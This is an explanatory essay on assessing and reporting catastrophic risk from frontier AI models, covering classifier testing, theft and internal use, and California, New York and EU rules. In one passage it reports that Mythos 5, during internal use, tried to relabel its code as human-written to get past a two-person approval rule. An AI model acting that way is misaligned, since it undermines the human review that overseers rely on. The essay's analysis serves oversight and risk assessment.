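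The newer wording is also stricter because the July policy includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the February report was concerned with weapons that could do far more. In his thezvi post on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold.

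Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits the second prediction. The company blocked advanced biology research on Fable 5 even though it had placed the model below the threshold. A rating above the threshold would have mattered more for security, because Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of models above CB-2 at roughly SL4, a level it no longer promises to reach alone.

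The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might not fall short came from an exercise in planning a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

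All six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it. If expertise made no difference and the ranking was random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

The result is consistent with Mythos 5 cancelling out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish this. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before launch.

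Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but very uncertain and higher than for any earlier model. It also said that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this. The low rating therefore depends partly on what a few governments want, which the company can't learn by testing its classifiers and which could change before it improves its security.

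### A model with no public users

Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so an assessment that covered only public services would put its risk at zero. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Model 2 heavily for programming, agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

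In its February report, Anthropic gave two examples of how internal use affects the risk that a model will sabotage the company's work, and both apply whether or not the model has customers. Serious harm would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

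An AI model can work around a block instead of stopping, even in ordinary work. Anthropic examined 886 internal uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and found nine in which this happened. In one, company rules required two people to approve code written by an AI agent. Mythos 5 tried to relabel its code as a human's so that the code would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

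Nine cases in 886 sessions is about 1%, and most were probably minor. But a company that ran 100,000 similar sessions could expect about 1,000 such cases. An assessment of internal use should therefore report the number of sessions and the controls that apply, as well as what the model can do.

Anthropic's July policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the model significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model meets this test, but it could decide this long after employees start using the model. The policy has no similar requirement for an internal model that is unusually good at biology, although a thief could steal it.

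It is also unclear how much more capable Model 2 is than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general index, which he equates to about a month of progress. He suspects this gap understates Model 2's ability, because its lead on the company's own research problems was much larger. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements between models.

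### What a pass after better safeguards certifies

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on a classifier and 12 succeed. Engineers retrain the classifier, and all 100 attacks now fail. This shows that they fixed the 12 known weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier will stop attacks nobody has tried.

A better test would use 100 new attacks. Even if all of them failed, the classifier might still let through 3% of attacks of that kind, because the chance of seeing no successes would then be:

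0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Real attackers can also learn from each other's failures and concentrate on what works, so the success rate of random attacks may understate the danger.

The improved result is still useful because it shows that specific safeguards withstood specific attacks on one service. But it is not evidence about the risk if the model is stolen, or if staff switch the classifier off for tests, as Anthropic did before its July incidents. The company's revised February rating shows that assessors can also overlook a channel that an otherwise good classifier doesn't cover.

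Passing a risk assessment is more reassuring when the model passes because the developer kept a dangerous ability out of its weights, as data filtering tries to do. Two models could get the same score for residual risk on the public service, one because it lacks the ability and the other because a classifier blocks its use. Only the first would still be fairly safe if stolen.

### The case for each figure

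Residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is what people face if the assessor has included every channel and judged the safeguards correctly. Reporting it also rewards companies for protecting the public. If regulators looked only at capability without safeguards, a company that spent heavily on classifiers would get the same rating as one that spent nothing, and it would have less reason to accept the cost and the annoyed customers.

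Counting safeguards also makes comparisons between models fairer. In February Anthropic protected Opus 4.6 with classifiers and other enhanced measures but kept Sonnet 4 under less extensive protections. Opus 4.6 was more capable in biology, but that alone couldn't show which service posed more risk.

The weakness of residual risk is that it can change quickly. In the earlier invented example, excellent safeguards on the service reduced the total risk to 0.051U a year, where U is the yearly harm if everybody had unguarded access. If those safeguards failed completely for one month, and attackers noticed at once, that month would add U/12, or about 0.083U, which is more than the whole year's expected risk from all channels combined. Reporting U, or at least the capability behind it, shows people how much depends on the safeguards working.

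A residual rating can also change when the assessors learn something new, even if the models are no more dangerous than before. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It explained in September that the change reflected its increased uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

Companies may also measure capability less carefully if they are confident in their safeguards. Anthropic says that when its mitigations keep the risk low, it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves work on a question that may no longer affect the release, but it gives less information to readers who are mainly worried about theft.

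A measure of a model's capability without safeguards still holds if a classifier fails. But it overstates the danger of a well-protected model, and the evidence for it can be thin. One chemical weapons trial compared seven chemists who used Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Surveys and small trials may be the best evidence available, but estimates based on them are still uncertain, as are estimates of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

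Anthropic also says that getting the best scientific work from a model usually takes expertise in both science and language models, so a typical attacker may do worse than Anthropic's testers. A thief who retrains the model, however, may do better. An assessor should therefore say which attacker the risk figure applies to and give a range.

### Reporting both, channel by channel

The best solution is to report capability without safeguards once, then estimate the residual risk separately for each channel. The June card already contains much of the material needed to do this for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

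| Channel | What Anthropic reported | What would make the assessment more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | New biology classifiers on Fable 5 | How much work it takes to get past them, and how much help an attacker then gets |
| Vetted users | A planned programme for approved biology research | How many people have access, and which safeguards still apply to them |
| Theft | A determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unguarded biology abilities | A range for the yearly chance of theft, and what different thieves could do |
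| Internal use | Examples of failures from 886 uses | How many runs lack each safeguard, and how many the company monitors |
| Published weights | No release of the weights | The same capability tests after malicious fine-tuning, if the developer plans to publish |

This would let a reader see what each improvement changes. A better classifier should change the first row, while stronger security should change the third. If an assessor combined everything into one rating of "low", a company could improve its public service, weaken its internal controls and report no change.

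Some of these numbers, particularly the chance of theft, would be little better than guesses, and a table can make them look more precise than they are. Publishing exact weaknesses could also help attackers. A company could give the public broad ranges and show independent reviewers the details. Anthropic's policy already requires that outside reviewers see nearly unredacted reports, but only in certain cases.

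Adding up the rows could count some attackers twice, as in the earlier formula. An assessor can correct for this, but readers given only a single rating can't work out the risk from each channel.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether their mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

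The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

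SB 53 doesn't set a minimum security level or a maximum acceptable risk. Developers mostly write their own rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. They must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so they might not have to report that a government quietly copied a model and kept it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it also relies mainly on frameworks that developers write themselves. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

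The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is stricter than California's rules in some respects. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. They must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

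The Code takes marginal risk into account by exempting a model from these security measures if a more capable one is already available to download. It also requires companies to explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. A company that relies on its classifiers or security should therefore say what would happen if they failed.

The EU rules are less clear about models that stay inside a company. The AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, and its introductory text excludes some that a company uses only for internal processes. The exclusion doesn't apply if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others. Whether the Act covers a model like Model 2 could therefore depend on whether the data and code it produces count as essential to the models that Anthropic sells.
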